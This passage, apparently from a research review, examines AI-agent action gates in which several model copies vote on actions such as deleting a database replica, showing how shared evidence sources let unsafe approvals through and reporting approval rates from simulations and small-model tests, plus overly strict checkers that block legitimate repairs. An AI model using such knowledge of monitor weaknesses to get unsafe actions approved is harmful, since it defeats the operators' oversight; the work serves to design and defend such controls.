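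The measurements also expire. He and Yu suggest using them for a limited time, typically 30 days, and withdrawing them immediately if a model, a tool or the document collection it searches changes. Model providers can make such changes without announcing them, so the company would have to keep running test cases to detect them. Until it has new measurements, it could require n − f approvals or refer the decisions to a person.

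The measurements also don't apply when an attacker chooses the cases and proposes only databases that every copy misjudges. The limit e must then hold for every proposal the attacker could make, so e = 5 for the panel of five.

### Counting root causes

A designer who can't measure e well can still trace what each copy depends on. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, September 2026) develops this approach. A root cause is something upstream that can go wrong, such as an outdated log or a faulty tool. For each root cause, the designer lists the copies it can affect. The designer then measures resilience as the smallest number of root causes that together can affect enough copies to approve an action.

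If an action needs three votes out of five and one outdated data source feeds three of the copies, the minimum number of root causes that can produce a wrong action is 1. Each copy can also make a mistake on its own, so this minimum never exceeds the number of votes required.

One case is a proposal to delete a read replica, a duplicate database that only answers queries. The safety rule allows the deletion if no queries are running and the replica is less than five seconds behind the original. Three queries are running, so the deletion is unsafe. The monitoring service CloudWatch wrongly reports no running queries, but the network traffic log and the database's own status report show the activity.

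Suppose the deletion needs two votes out of three. If all three copies read CloudWatch, one false report can mislead enough of them to approve the deletion, so the count is 1. If each copy reads a different source, two copies with true reports can outvote one with a false report, so the count is 2. Requiring all three votes, still with separate sources, would raise the count to 3.

Adding copies without raising the number of votes required can't increase the minimum number of root causes needed for the panel to approve a wrong action. If the panel grows from five to nine and still needs three votes, the three copies that share the outdated source can still approve the action. To increase the minimum, the company has to give copies different sources or change the voting rule. For example, if an action needs four votes and no root cause affects more than two copies, a wrong approval requires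 at least two root causes.

He and Yu prove only that a wrong approval takes at least as many failed causes as the count, provided that every wrong approval traces back to a listed cause and the list of connections is complete. The count is not a probability. Two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong 1% of the time, which is worse than one source that is wrong 0.1% of the time. A copy also does not always believe the bad evidence that reaches it.

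A missing connection makes the count too high. The company might give its three copies the access log, the billing system and the monitoring tool, and record a count of 2 for a two-vote rule. If all three services take their list of active databases from the same inventory, one wrong entry can mislead every copy, so the true count is 1. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for agents, notes that a link in a map of evidence shows why two judgments may depend on each other, but a missing link doesn't prove that they are independent. He and Yu recommend treating unknown connections as shared. This helps with gaps the company knows about, but not with a false record of where the evidence came from.

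### Shared and separated evidence

He and Yu compared shared and separated evidence in a simulation of three copies voting on unsafe actions when one source had gone wrong. The panels approved the unsafe action at these rates:

| Models | Evidence | Two votes of three needed | All three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
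| Different | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu used a simulation with no language models. They programmed the dependence into it, so that when a source failed, each copy it reached approved the action with a fixed, high probability. If that probability is 94%, simple arithmetic gives a wrong majority 99% of the time, even without running the simulation. The figures confirm that the program follows the formula, but they don't measure how often real models accept a false report.

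The comparison between models is even weaker, because the "different models" in the simulation differed in little more than their labels. The 6.7% for three copies of the same model also excludes faults in the model itself. All three copies would share a misconception built into that model, which would bring the count back to 1.

He and Yu specify a benchmark for real models but report no results on it. It has 120 tasks, 80 of them unsafe, and includes the read replica.

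Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, did run a similar comparison with real models, though small ones. Agents proposed changes to systems such as data pipelines and storage, and two model calls both had to approve each change. The team varied whether the second call used the same model and whether it read from the same source:

| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved |
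|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped far more than changing the model, as in the simulation. But the independent source left many more unsafe approvals than the simulation would suggest, and changing the model made a real difference. Part of that difference probably arose because the second model was stricter. When reading the independent source, it wrongly rejected 62.8% of safe proposals, compared with 26.5% for the first model.

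Separation also stops helping when all the sources fail together. When every source was out of date, the panel with both changes still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. Zheng and colleagues also tested these small models on questions about financial documents and found no comparable benefit from an independent source. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the task and on whether the models can use the better evidence.

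Even correct evidence can go out of date between the vote and the action. In a test on a live database, another program changed the data just after the last check. Systems that only checked beforehand let unsafe actions through. When the database rechecked the whole condition and carried out the action in one indivisible operation, no unsafe effects occurred in 216 trials. This works for conditions that a database can test itself, such as "no queries are running".

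### Requiring separate evidence instead of more votes

In November, He and Yu (2026) stopped counting agreeing models in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*. In their new design, measuring systems sign their observations, and language models use them to build a step-by-step argument for an action. An ordinary program checks each step and counts how many complete arguments rest on separate sources. If an action requires k such arguments, the system can tolerate k − 1 faulty sources. Five models that read the same log add only one argument to the count.

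The program also tracks every listed explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Suppose a company's main database stops answering. It may have crashed, in which case a backup should take over. But it may still be running, cut off by a network fault, and letting the backup take over would then leave two databases accepting conflicting changes. The program lets the backup take over only if that is safe under every remaining explanation. Otherwise it runs a test that changes nothing, such as checking the database through another connection.

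Strict checking can also stop useful work. In an early trial with 40 cases and five models, it blocked every unsafe action but also all 19 repairs the system should have made. He and Yu then let models resubmit badly formatted arguments and added the harmless tests. They report no unsafe approvals in later experiments as long as the design's assumptions held, though they labelled the benchmarks themselves.

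Those assumptions are substantial. A signature proves which sensor sent a reading, but a faulty sensor can sign a false one. Somebody also has to write down the possible explanations and the rules for a safe action. He and Yu acknowledge that once this is done, an ordinary program handles small, well-structured cases faster and more reliably than a language model. The read replica is probably such a case, since its safety rule needs only two measurements. Sensors can't measure whether the auditors will want a database next year, so that decision still depends on the judgment of people or models.
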